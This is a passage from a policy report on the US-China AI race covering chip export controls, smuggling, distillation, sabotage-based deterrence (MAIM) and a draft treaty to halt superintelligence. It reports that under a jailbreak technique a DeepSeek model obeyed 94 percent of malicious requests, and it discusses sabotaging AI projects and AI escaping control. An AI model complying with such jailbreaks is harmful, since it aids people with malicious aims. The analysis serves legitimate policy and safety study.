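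A rule in force since 19 November 2026 closes most of this gap. It requires an American licence to supply or run a foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies more than a small amount of computing power, equal to about 760 Nvidia H100 chips. Existing operators have 90 days to get one. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the rule may face a legal challenge because the government had previously advised that its export rules did not cover renting out computing power, and had asked Congress for new authority.

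| What a Chinese company might want | American policy in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Nvidia's Blackwell chips and their successors | Washington presumes it will refuse a licence |
| H200s and similar chips | Washington decides case by case |
| Graphics cards just below the performance limits | No licence needed |
| A large amount of computing power in a foreign data centre | Licence needed, unless the chips only run commercial recommendation systems |
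| Computing power in a data centre inside the United States | The November rule does not apply |
| High-bandwidth memory or the most advanced chipmaking machines | The United States and its allies block sales |

### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's *2028*, published in May 2026, argues for closing the remaining gaps. Anthropic would benefit because its Chinese competitors would have fewer chips and less output from Anthropic's models to learn from, and American buyers could buy the chips that did not go to China. The company would also gain from the export promotion that the paper recommends.

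In the first scenario, Washington tightens the controls and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028. Democracies use the time to strengthen their computer defences and write the rules for AI, and most of the world uses American systems. In the second, Washington does nothing more and China stays a few months behind. China makes up for its slightly weaker models by putting them into its factories and armed forces faster. Huawei and Alibaba fill data centres in poorer countries with older Chinese chips, which China can spare because its own developers are using American ones.

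Unlike Aschenbrenner, Anthropic expects an "ongoing contest for advantage" with no finish line. But it shares his view that a close race is bad for safety, because companies release models sooner and governments hesitate to regulate. It also says Chinese developers take fewer precautions. As of 2025, only three of the 13 leading ones had published any safety test results. When CAISI tried a common trick for getting around safeguards, a DeepSeek model obeyed 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. Those tests concern misuse by people, so they are weak evidence about which country's developers would be better at keeping control of a superintelligence, and neither scenario includes a loss of control.

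The paper asks for three sets of measures:

- **Chips and equipment.** Congress should fund stricter enforcement against smuggling, and the government should restrict rented chips abroad and tighten controls on chipmaking equipment and its maintenance.
- **Distillation.** Congress should make clear that large-scale unauthorised distillation is illegal, and American companies should be able to share information about it with each other and the government.
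- **Exports.** The government should promote American AI abroad, so that other countries do not come to depend on Chinese systems.

Anthropic does not show how it arrived at a lead of 12 to 24 months, but the Institute for Progress's estimates allow a rough check. They suggest that a 16-fold compute advantage would produce a lead of about 13 months without distillation, or about 3.25 months for each doubling of the advantage. A study that Anthropic cites projects that tighter controls would give the United States about 11 times China's compute, which at that rate would mean a lead of about 11 months. A 24-month lead would require about 170 times China's compute.

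The lower end of Anthropic's range is therefore plausible if distillation stops almost completely. Reaching the upper end would take more than that, and Anthropic expects recursive self-improvement to make the difference. More compute lets a company run more experiments and find better algorithms, and AI that does research would speed this up. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote in December that better algorithms had contributed more to recent progress than extra compute had. But many people also expect recursive self-improvement to make AI hard to control, so a lead gained this way would hasten the danger it was supposed to give researchers time to study.

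The paper reported that Chinese developers seemed to be moving away from open models, but the summer's releases moved back toward them.

### A coalition of democracies

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei proposed turning the controls into an alliance. Democracies would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely with one another and deny them to adversaries. They would also coordinate their safety rules, defend one another against hostile AI, and share AI's economic benefits. Members would have to reject AI-powered repression. The coalition would start with like-minded democracies and admit other countries as they met its standards. Amodei hopes the whole world would eventually join.

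The proposal rests on a belief that AI will dominate military and economic power. Amodei compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing World War II Marines. As first steps, he supports the OVERWATCH bill, which would let Congress review and block chip sales to China, and the MATCH bill, which would press allies to adopt American limits on chipmaking equipment.

The alliance would make the controls harder to evade, since Dutch, Japanese, South Korean and Taiwanese companies supply parts of the chip supply chain that American law reaches only indirectly. It would also combine negotiation with dominance, because it offers China membership as well as threatening it with exclusion. But to join, China's government would have to give up much of its system of surveillance and censorship. A coalition meant only to prevent an AI catastrophe could ask for much less, such as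 inspections and limits on the most capable models, without asking any country to change its politics.

American policy has not followed Amodei's principle. In July 2026 the Commerce Department let the government of the United Arab Emirates, an absolute monarchy, and certain companies there receive AI chips without licences (Bureau of Industry and Security, *News and Updates*, 2026). Washington cited the Emirates' help to the American military and promises of investment in the United States.

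### The chips China gets anyway

The Institute for Progress estimates that China had the equivalent of about 4.6 million H100s in 2026, counting rented ones, and will have 8.8 million in 2027, according to ServerNews. American designs would make up about 65 percent of the 2027 total in this forecast, which predates the November rule. The think tank also attributes 24 percent of China's compute in 2026 to renting and 22 percent to smuggling, according to Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*. Each share is equivalent to about a million H100s.

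The strongest evidence that the controls work is in China's own chip production. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* considers a scenario in which Huawei makes 800,000 AI chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimate, then two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. Even then, Huawei's total computing power would fall from 5 percent of Nvidia's to 2 percent, because Nvidia is growing faster. Huawei's most powerful chip has about half the performance of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to remain three to four years behind until at least 2030. Huawei has since moved one of its next chips up by nine months, to early 2027, but a new design does not solve the shortage of memory.

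Enforcement against smuggling has been much weaker. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) found evidence in indictments and press investigations that nearly 300,000 H100s' worth of chips had gone missing or reached China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate, which allows for undetected smuggling, is more than twice as high. In March 2026 prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two others over a scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of technology. In another case, an American inspector visited a warehouse in Southeast Asia to check on a company's servers and saw dummies bearing stickers peeled from the real ones. The indictment alleges that the real servers, worth at least $510 million, had gone to China.

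Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold to China* describes other routes that the monitoring group C4ADS documented. Chinese universities bought chips through small resellers, as part of larger contracts. Other shipments passed through Vietnam or India, or through shell companies that hid the buyer. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had long said there was no evidence of smuggling. On 3 December 2026 he told a Senate committee that he believed smuggling did happen, according to *Chip-Exportkontrollen* (2026), a German article for investors.

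Some evidence suggests that enforcement helps. 80,000 Hours reports that after Washington threatened to restrict shipments to Malaysia, the country began to require export permits for AI chips, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 percent. Some of that trade may have moved to other countries. In 2025 the United States had only eight export-control officers abroad, though Mint reports that the government expected to have 20 by the end of 2026.

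### Copying without the chips

Distillation also weakens the controls, because developers who use it need fewer chips. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that the technique has ordinary uses. Companies distil their own large models into small, cheap ones, and OpenAI sells its customers tools for doing so. The dispute is over copying a competitor's model without permission.

Copying saves compute because a model can learn much of a skill from a successful answer without repeating all the failures that came before it. American companies increasingly train models by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error that sets them hard problems and rewards successful attempts. This method now takes more than half of their compute. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that one small DeepSeek model improved from 14.6 to 45.8 percent on a mathematics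 test after training on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's strongest model. The article also reports Anthropic's finding that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from Anthropic's models in five months.

If distillation halves the American lead, as the Institute for Progress estimates, it helps Chinese developers as much as having four times as many chips would.

American companies have begun hiding their models' step-by-step reasoning and blocking suspicious accounts. Anthropic says its measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, but may cost it 5 to 7 percent of its revenue. It expects distillers to find ways around them. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* explains that coding will be especially hard to protect because a customer has to see the program that a model writes and the actions it takes. A Chinese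 developer can run the program, keep it if it works, and train on it without seeing the reasoning.

Controlling access by nationality has not worked well either. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended two of its most capable models to comply with a Commerce Department order, but the department lifted the order within weeks. OpenAI and Google have sold AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Chinese companies, which current law allows, according to the Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why*.

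Distillation doesn't explain all of China's progress. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* points to original Chinese research that American specialists recognise, and argues that copying can improve a model only so far. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned his AI researchers from distilling other companies' models. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, he reportedly told them that copying Claude might narrow the gap but would make it hard to overtake. Distillation thus gives Americans less reason to fear that China will pull ahead, but it makes a two-year lead very hard to keep.

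### Has the gap widened?

The US lead has not widened so far. Britain's AISI found that the lag of the best open models shrank from 6–10 months for most of 2025 to 4–7 months by July 2026, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. Critics conclude that four years of controls have failed, while supporters reply that China might have caught up completely without them.

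Chinese developers support the second view. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek said in 2024 that money had never been his company's problem, but that the bans on advanced chips were. Anthropic cites an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of receiving American chips "huge, really huge". Executives have a motive to blame a shortage for disappointing results, and Anthropic chose quotations that suited its case. But the same companies have rented chips abroad at great expense and bought more than a million American graphics cards made mainly for games and design work, which they would be unlikely to do if Chinese chips were good enough.

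The controls were also looser than their critics assume. For the first year Chinese companies could buy slightly slower Nvidia chips, and for most of the time they could rent the best ones. The November rule is therefore a better test of the controls. ChinaTalk estimates that each tenth of China's rented compute that the rule actually cuts off will delay the growth of China's frontier compute by a little over a month by the end of 2028. Its headline estimate is a six-month delay.

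The effect on the models would be smaller. Losing every rented chip would reduce the compute China can use to train frontier models by about a third. America's compute advantage would grow by half, which at 3.25 months per doubling would add about two months to its lead. Stopping distillation would add more than three times as much.

Early signs suggest that the rule is working to some extent. A day after it took effect, a data centre company that works with Alibaba gave up a deposit to cancel a $49 million land purchase in Malaysia, according to Mint. Z.ai has postponed releases because it has fewer chips, according to Tom's Hardware. Enforcement is uncertain, though. Huang resigned in November during a scandal over diverted chips, and Trump pressed Nvidia's board to bring him back. ChinaTalk also warns that the exemption for recommendation systems could be very large, because ByteDance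 is probably the main tenant of the biggest Malaysian sites and can describe much of its work as recommendation.

### Self-sufficiency and dependence

A common objection is that the controls push China to build a chip industry that Washington cannot influence. DeepSeek is rewriting its software to run on Huawei's chips, and Beijing now steers companies away from American ones. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) describes how the chip shortage forces Chinese companies to choose between getting the best model now and protecting themselves against future sanctions.

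Anthropic replies that China set out to make its own chips years before the controls and still cannot make enough, partly because it cannot buy the best equipment. Both sides may be right, but about different periods. If superintelligence arrives in 2028, it matters little that China might make excellent chips in 2035. If it takes until 2040, the controls may have gained the United States a few years and then left it with no influence over China's chip supply. People who expect superintelligence soon therefore have more reason to support the controls.

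Supporters of chip sales want to keep China dependent on American chips instead. Huang argues that the world's AI should be built on American technology, a position that serves Nvidia's interest in regaining its Chinese customers. American officials concluded that selling the H200 while withholding newer chips could slow China's push for independence and preserve the American lead, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. Dependence could also help negotiations, because China would risk losing access to chips it relies on.

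This plan works only if China agrees to depend on American chips, and Beijing has shown that it will not. It limits purchases of American chips but makes exceptions for companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba, so China can use those chips to stay close to the United States in AI while keeping the rest of its market for Huawei.

The sales could also be very large. The Institute for Progress estimated that, with no exports or smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much of the AI compute produced in 2026 as China. Unrestricted H200 sales could cut that advantage to between 6.7 and 1.2 times. The 1.2 figure assumes very high Chinese demand, and the actual rule limits sales. Even so, if all 900,000 chips that Washington approved were H200s, they would equal about a fifth of China's compute.

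Other critics think the controls restrict the wrong thing. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that China gains data and experience by using AI throughout its factories, which takes far fewer advanced chips than training a frontier model. The Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* adds that AI spreads too widely and changes too quickly for one country to contain. These objections are strong if the aim is to stay ahead in manufacturing or robotics, but they matter less if the main aim is to delay a Chinese superintelligence, since training one would probably still take an enormous number of chips.

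### Controls and the chance of an agreement

The controls look to Beijing like an attempt to keep China permanently behind, and Sullivan's phrase about the largest possible lead supports that reading. China responded to the October 2022 rule by accusing Washington of trying to "maliciously block and suppress" its companies. In a security dilemma, a government that suspects its rival of this will build its own chip supply and doubt any later offer to slow down together. China might reasonably think the United States wanted a freeze to make its lead permanent.

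Defenders can answer that the two governments opened their dialogue on AI in 2026 with most of the controls still in place, and that the sale of H200s brought no Chinese offer to limit AI. But the sale doesn't show how Beijing would respond to a direct exchange, because Washington relaxed the rule for a share of the revenue and did not ask for any such limit. The stated purpose of the controls also matters, since limits that end once both countries accept inspections would be easier for China to tolerate than limits meant to keep it behind permanently.

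Some supporters of negotiation want controls as something to trade away in a bargain. The Institute for Progress recommends tighter controls partly for the "time and leverage" they would give the United States in managing AI that does its own research. A shortage of chips would also limit what China could gain by secretly breaking an agreement, because it could not speed up much without more compute.

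Export controls could also help inspectors verify an agreement to limit AI, which would require knowing roughly how many chips each country has and where they are. Smuggled chips are the hardest to count. Epoch's low and high estimates of smuggling differ by 1.3 million H100s. By ChinaTalk's estimate, that is more compute than Anthropic was using at the end of 2025, so a frontier company's worth of chips could go uncounted. To train a frontier model, their owners would still have to bring the chips together in a large data centre, which would be easier to notice.

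The November rule requires foreign data centres to identify their customers, and those records could later show whether China was keeping an agreement. Nvidia has built software that can indicate which country a chip is in, but it opposes the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require such checks. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the United States needs more of this information even if it never uses the information to cut off anyone's access.

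A ban and monitoring can also work against each other. A company that legally buys an H200 has to identify itself and describe its security, while a smuggler hides both the chip and its owner. If the main purpose were to check compliance with an agreement, Washington might do better to sell China a limited number of chips that report their location than to sell none and lose track of the smuggled ones. Either method would reveal less as China made more of its own chips, and inspectors would need access to Chinese factories and data centres.

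## Sabotage and war: the deterrence proposal of Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang

Export controls slow a rival by denying it chips. A government that feared permanent defeat could go further and wreck the rival's data centres. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) predict that rivals would sabotage any country that came close to dominance through AI, so no bid for dominance could succeed. They call this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack and survive the retaliation.

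Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. Eric Schmidt used to run Google and invests in military technology. When the paper came out in March 2025, Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI, which sold AI services to the American armed forces. Schmidt and Wang therefore stood to gain from the paper's advice that the United States put more AI into its military.

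### How the standoff would work

Like Aschenbrenner, Hendrycks and colleagues believe that superintelligence could give one country a decisive strategic advantage. Rivals could not trust that country to use its power kindly, and they would suffer too if it lost control of its AI. They would therefore try to stop it from building superintelligence, starting quietly and escalating if that failed.

| Step | What the rival does | Main limitation |
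|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Watches the project and steals its methods | Does not slow the project |
| Covert sabotage | Secretly spoils a training run | Developers can return to an earlier copy of the model |
| Open cyberattack | Disables a data centre or its power supply | The victim may retaliate |
| Missile strike | Destroys data centres | The victim may have nuclear weapons |
| Wider hostilities | Threatens targets unrelated to AI | A general war may follow |

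Each step gives the leading country a chance to back down before the next. To make the process more predictable, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to tell each other which projects they would attack. They also recommend allowing inspections and building data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang oppose a Manhattan Project for AI for much the same reason as Katzke and Futerman: China would detect the project and have reason to attack. They also reject a voluntary moratorium, because a country that stopped could not make the others stop. Under their proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the threat of sabotage would enforce restraint.

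Hendrycks and colleagues still want the United States to compete by making advanced chips at home instead of relying on Taiwan and by using AI throughout its economy and armed forces. They also want it to keep dangerous models away from terrorists. Their TIME article, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, presented deterrence partly as a way to maintain strategic advantage and restrain rivals. But because the United States leads in AI, the first project to provoke sabotage would probably be American. Under their plan, the United States could stay ahead only as long as China did not think the lead was about to become permanent.

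### Would each side know when to act?

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, compare the proposal with nuclear deterrence. A missile launch is unmistakable. The country under attack can see the missiles coming, knows who fired them, and will have enough weapons left to devastate the attacker. For sabotage to deter in a similar way, both governments would have to know which line they must not cross and be able to see the other cross it. The threat would also have to be believable, and an attack would have to stay limited instead of starting a war.

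Hendrycks has suggested a red line at recursive self-improvement, when thousands of AIs do AI research without human help. But companies approach this point gradually. If the share of a company's code that AI writes rose from 80 to 90 and then 99 percent, and AI also began choosing the experiments, there would be no clear moment to attack. Wildeford and Delaney call this the "salami slicing" problem.

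The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) campaigns for an international halt to superintelligence. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2023 that countries should be willing to bomb a data centre that broke such a halt, so MIRI does not object to threats in principle. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis objects that Hendrycks's red line comes too late, because once AI can do all the research, superintelligence might follow before a foreign government notices and decides what to do.

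In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that in most forecasts this last stage takes months to years. They add that a threat can deter without specifying exactly what would trigger it. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no country has tested how destructive it would have to be. But outside a war, a rival would gain little by shutting down the American power grid, whereas a country close to superintelligence would have much more to gain by testing how far it could go.

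Detecting that a rival has crossed the line may be even harder. Hendrycks and colleagues say governments could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. MIRI finds this circular, because a government needs to see inside a project before it can make a precise threat. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that spies can already see a lot because most companies have poor security. That is a good answer for now, but poor security also lets spies steal models, so companies and governments have strong reasons to fix it.

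Even a well-informed spy might misjudge a model's future capabilities, because its own developers cannot reliably predict them. Jason Ross Arnold argues similarly in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), and warns that a sudden jump in capability could surprise a government. DeepSeek's R1 surprised investors even though the company had published much of its research.

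Abecassis would draw the line earlier, at the making of advanced chips or the concentration of compute in large data centres. Outsiders can see factories and data centres much more easily than they can judge software. Such a limit would mean giving up some useful AI. A cap on each country's total compute would bind the United States long before China, which has about a sixth as much. A cap on the size of a single data centre would treat them more equally.

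### Would sabotage stop a determined country?

Abecassis doubts that sabotage would work. The Stuxnet worm, the best-known case of industrial sabotage by computer, damaged Iranian centrifuges used to enrich uranium, but it probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. AI developers monitor training closely and can restart from a saved copy. Abecassis has also taken part in war games in which the American and Chinese teams sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both sides slowed down but neither stopped.

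However, China might be able to prevent American dominance by delaying the American programme without ending it. The American lead in 2026 was four to eight months, so an attack that set American developers back six months would remove most or all of it. Against a lead of 24 months, China would need four such attacks or a far more destructive one. If the United States responded by setting Chinese developers back six months as well, its original lead would be restored.

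Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND raised another objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A country loses its superintelligence programme whether it gives in to the threat or ignores it and is successfully sabotaged, so it may as well keep going and hope the sabotage fails. This is a serious problem, but the two losses are not quite equal. A country that stops short of superintelligence keeps its data centres and can still sell ordinary AI. It would lose both in a missile strike.

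Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that deterrence can help even if it doesn't stop every project. A country that expects sabotage has to spend money on defences, which leaves less for research. If it ignores several warnings and refuses to negotiate, its rivals learn something about its intentions.

### Would anyone dare?

China might fear the American response to sabotage more than it fears American superintelligence. In 2018, the first Trump administration said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the United States does not have to accept the standoff. It could promise massive retaliation, protect its data centres and hide its progress. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than mutual sabotage without clear rules, and it would keep an American victory possible.

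Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas China and the United States both do. Attacks on nuclear programmes also have a mixed record. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein started a larger and more secret weapons programme.

In December 2025, Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* estimated the probability of each step in the argument. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60 percent chance that it would attack and delay American AI by at least six months. If it did, he gives a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down instead of risking a world war. Multiplying the three gives about a 25 percent chance that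 all of this would happen.

The same figures imply a 17 percent chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down. In the remaining 58 percent of cases, China does not carry out sabotage on that scale. These are one analyst's guesses, but they show how dangerous the proposal could be, since a confrontation in which neither side gives way is about two-thirds as likely as a successful standoff. In Delaney's version, even the successful cases involve real attacks, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat will usually be enough.

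### Preventive war and Taiwan

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, name three dangers of a race between the United States and China. The United States might lose, the race might cause a war, or humanity might lose control of AI. They focus most on loss of control, because a war or a defeat would at least leave people in charge. But the danger of war could arise first, before anyone had built superintelligence.

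A race would push both countries' armed forces to automate, leaving commanders less time to think in a crisis. A country that was falling behind might even let a computer decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union partly automated this decision with its "dead hand" system. AI also makes it harder to judge who is stronger, because nobody can count it like planes or missiles. Each government might enter a war expecting to win, and one of them might not know that hackers had already disabled its weapons.

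The greater worry is preventive war, in which a country attacks because it expects to be much weaker later. Rendall and colleagues doubt this would happen over AI, for several reasons. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and many politicians regard it as science fiction. An attack might not destroy the programme. A government also seems unlikely to risk nuclear war over an activity that looks harmless. Yet the United States accepted some risk of nuclear war in 1962 to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba. Rendall and colleagues think a similar gamble would be most likely if one country could see that its rival's AI was already improving itself.

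Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, study the conditions for such a war in more detail. A revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, concludes that the odds depend heavily on what leaders believe AI will do. Warning a leader can therefore make an attack more likely if it convinces him that superintelligence means total victory, because he then has more reason to attack a rival that is about to build it. A leader who mainly fears loss of control must also worry about his own country's companies, and bombing the rival's data centres would not reduce that danger. Warnings about loss of control are therefore more likely to lead to an agreement than warnings about defeat.

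Taiwan increases the danger because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, China claims it, and the United States might fight to defend it. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to become a war. A blockade would let China slow American AI development without attacking American territory. Export controls already deny China many of the chips made in Taiwan, so it would also lose less if the factories stopped.

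A blockade would not shut down existing US data centres, so it would do more to stop a project planned for three years' time than one close to success. But Delaney notes that once fighting had begun over Taiwan, an attack on data centres in the United States would no longer seem extraordinary. A war that started for other reasons could therefore become a war over AI.

### Could AI defeat nuclear deterrence?

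These arguments mostly assume that superintelligence could make China's nuclear weapons useless. If it could not, China would have much less reason to attack, and the United States would have less reason to race. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford University, makes this argument in a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*.

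Fearon thinks even a far more advanced country could not count on destroying all of a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons, or on intercepting those that survived. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, disconnect their controls from outside networks and find other ways to deliver a bomb. The attacker could not rehearse the whole operation. If an attack destroyed 99 percent of China's 600 warheads, six would remain. Fearon concludes that even a country with enormous economic and military advantages could not safely invade a nuclear power. He worries more that AI will help small groups make biological or chemical weapons.

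Rendall and colleagues reply that something can be hard to imagine without being improbable. They note that people who knew nothing of viruses could not have imagined modern biological warfare, and they compare humans trying to guess what a superintelligence could do with gorillas trying to guess how humans might defeat them. This is a fair warning against certainty, but it gives no reason to think that superintelligence would probably defeat nuclear deterrence. Fearon at least identifies specific obstacles an attacker would have to overcome.

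Even if Fearon is right, leaders may not believe him. Karl Mueller argues in the same collection that a government could attack because it feared a disarming strike, even if such a strike was impossible. A well-protected Chinese nuclear force would therefore make both countries safer, since Beijing would have less reason to panic about American progress. This is a problem for supporters of dominance over China, because their plan works only if China's nuclear weapons stop protecting the country.

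### Would faster progress be safer?

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, thinks the most dangerous time is the long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives, when governments have to guess what their rivals can do and may guess wrong. She thinks a faster and more open race would shorten this period and give everyone a clearer idea of what AI can and cannot do. AGI might then help governments make better predictions and avoid misunderstandings.

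Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, argues the opposite in the same volume. Competition already makes companies neglect safety and security, and the consequences get worse as AI becomes more capable. Brundage also warns that a government might strike first if it thought a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons.

Kreps's argument is strongest if the race is open, but a country trying to win has good reasons for secrecy. Faster progress also makes a short lead matter more, because a few months then amount to a much larger gap in capability. Speed might therefore shorten the period of uncertainty but make each month of it more frightening. Openness would reduce uncertainty at any speed, so Kreps makes a better case for openness than for going faster.

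### Should AI projects be easy to attack?

Deterrence by sabotage requires AI projects to stay vulnerable. According to Delaney, countries that wanted it to work would put data centres in remote places and would not raise their companies' computer security to the highest level, because rivals need to be able to see inside the projects and do limited damage. If a project could resist every cyberattack, rivals could stop it only with missiles, a situation Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider dangerously unstable.

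But a country that wants time for safety research needs to stop others from stealing its models, and weak security also helps criminals and terrorists. Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep AI from terrorists while leaving it exposed to rival governments. This is possible in principle because governments have far better hackers than terrorists do, but companies would have to aim for a fairly precise level of security, and few politicians would want to defend that after a theft.

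RAND researchers have proposed resilience instead. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr combines it with mutual restraint and reassurance. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) would make the American AI industry harder to disrupt, so that rivals gain less by attacking it. More broadly, they want the United States to get through the arrival of AGI safely whether or not it comes first. A country that expects to be safe in second place has less reason to race or to start a war. But resilience does not protect it from an AI that escapes control, and a well-protected American project would alarm China more unless Washington also showed restraint.

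This is a problem for supporters of an overwhelming lead. If superintelligence would make China's nuclear deterrent useless, China has a strong motive to attack before the superintelligence is complete, and if it would not, the lead is worth much less than they claim. Their best answer is that American nuclear weapons would deter China from attacking until it was too late. That might be true, but the United States would be relying on China to stay calm while China lost its ability to defend itself.

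The threat of sabotage could help negotiators by giving both governments a reason to accept limits and a way to punish cheating. For this reason, Hendrycks and Khoja see deterrence as a route to monitoring that both sides agree to. But a government that has just suffered an attack on its data centres may be less willing to let the attacker's inspectors into those that remain.

Rendall and colleagues suggest that countries start by giving their rivals methods that make AI safer, which requires neither threats nor trust. Each country has a reason to do this because none wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon, because a stolen Soviet bomb would have endangered Americans too.

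## A treaty to halt superintelligence and the problem of checking it

The United States and China could agree not to start superintelligence projects, instead of threatening to sabotage each other's. MIRI, which campaigns for such an agreement, has produced the most detailed draft. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose that the two countries lead a coalition to halt the development of superintelligence until it can be built safely, which might take decades. They think that superintelligence built with present methods would probably cause human extinction, and that even a 10 percent chance of extinction would justify a halt.

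The Statement on Superintelligence, a public appeal organised by the Future of Life Institute, had made the same demand a month earlier. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that this could be done safely, and "strong public buy-in". Tens of thousands of people signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. The call is one sentence long and does not mention enforcement, which takes up most of the draft treaty.

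### Limits on training, chips and research

The treaty defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely test for that, so the treaty limits what developers need to build it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) explains that an ideal agreement might approve each model based on evidence that it is safe. Researchers do not yet know what that evidence should look like, so the amount of computation used in training serves as a substitute.

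| Activity | Rule in the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Training with less than 10^22 operations | No permission needed |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 operations | Allowed with approval and monitoring, using only techniques on an approved list |
| Training with more than 10^24 operations | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 operations | Prohibited |
| Keeping chips worth more than 16 Nvidia H100s together | Allowed only in monitored facilities |
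| Running existing models | Allowed |

DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, so the treaty would have prohibited it. Scher and colleagues call their limits on training guesses that negotiators should revise. They set them low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and a limit set too high could be fatal.

The chip limit is meant to make secret training too slow to be worthwhile. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their top speed, they would need four years to reach 10^24 operations, but only five months to reach the 10^23 limit for further training. The shorter time is a weak point, because further training has produced much of the recent progress in AI and anyone can download an open-weight model to start from. The largest open-weight models would be difficult to train this way. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters,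 which would not fit in the memory of 16 H100s even at half a byte per parameter.

The treaty also restricts research, because better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, inspectors would have to monitor clusters a third as large each year, and eventually home computers. A single idea can also reduce the computation needed suddenly. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, reduced it about sevenfold, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

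Under the treaty, governments would ban research that advances general-purpose AI or makes the treaty harder to check. Work on specialised systems such as self-driving cars would continue. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the banned research, few enough for governments to interview many of them. Inspectors would also check permitted training runs for unfamiliar techniques, which would suggest secret research.

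### Members, outsiders and costs

A council, initially made up of the United States and China, would run the treaty. Most decisions would need both votes, and either country could veto the technical body that carries out inspections. The council has to approve surprise inspections, and if that approval also needs both votes, each government could block a search of its own sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this problem by letting a surprise inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes against it.

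Other countries would have strong reasons to join. Members could use AI chips under supervision, while outsiders would lose access to the chips and the equipment for making them. If an outsider tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions and then take stronger measures to disrupt the project. This last resort is similar to the sabotage described in the deterrence proposal.

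Scher and colleagues think this severity is necessary. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries stopped, somebody else would catch up within a couple of years. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has survived even though India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea built nuclear weapons outside it, but an agreement on superintelligence might not survive one such failure.

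They concede that the treaty would have large costs:

- People would go without some of the benefits of more capable AI.
- AI companies and financial markets would suffer.
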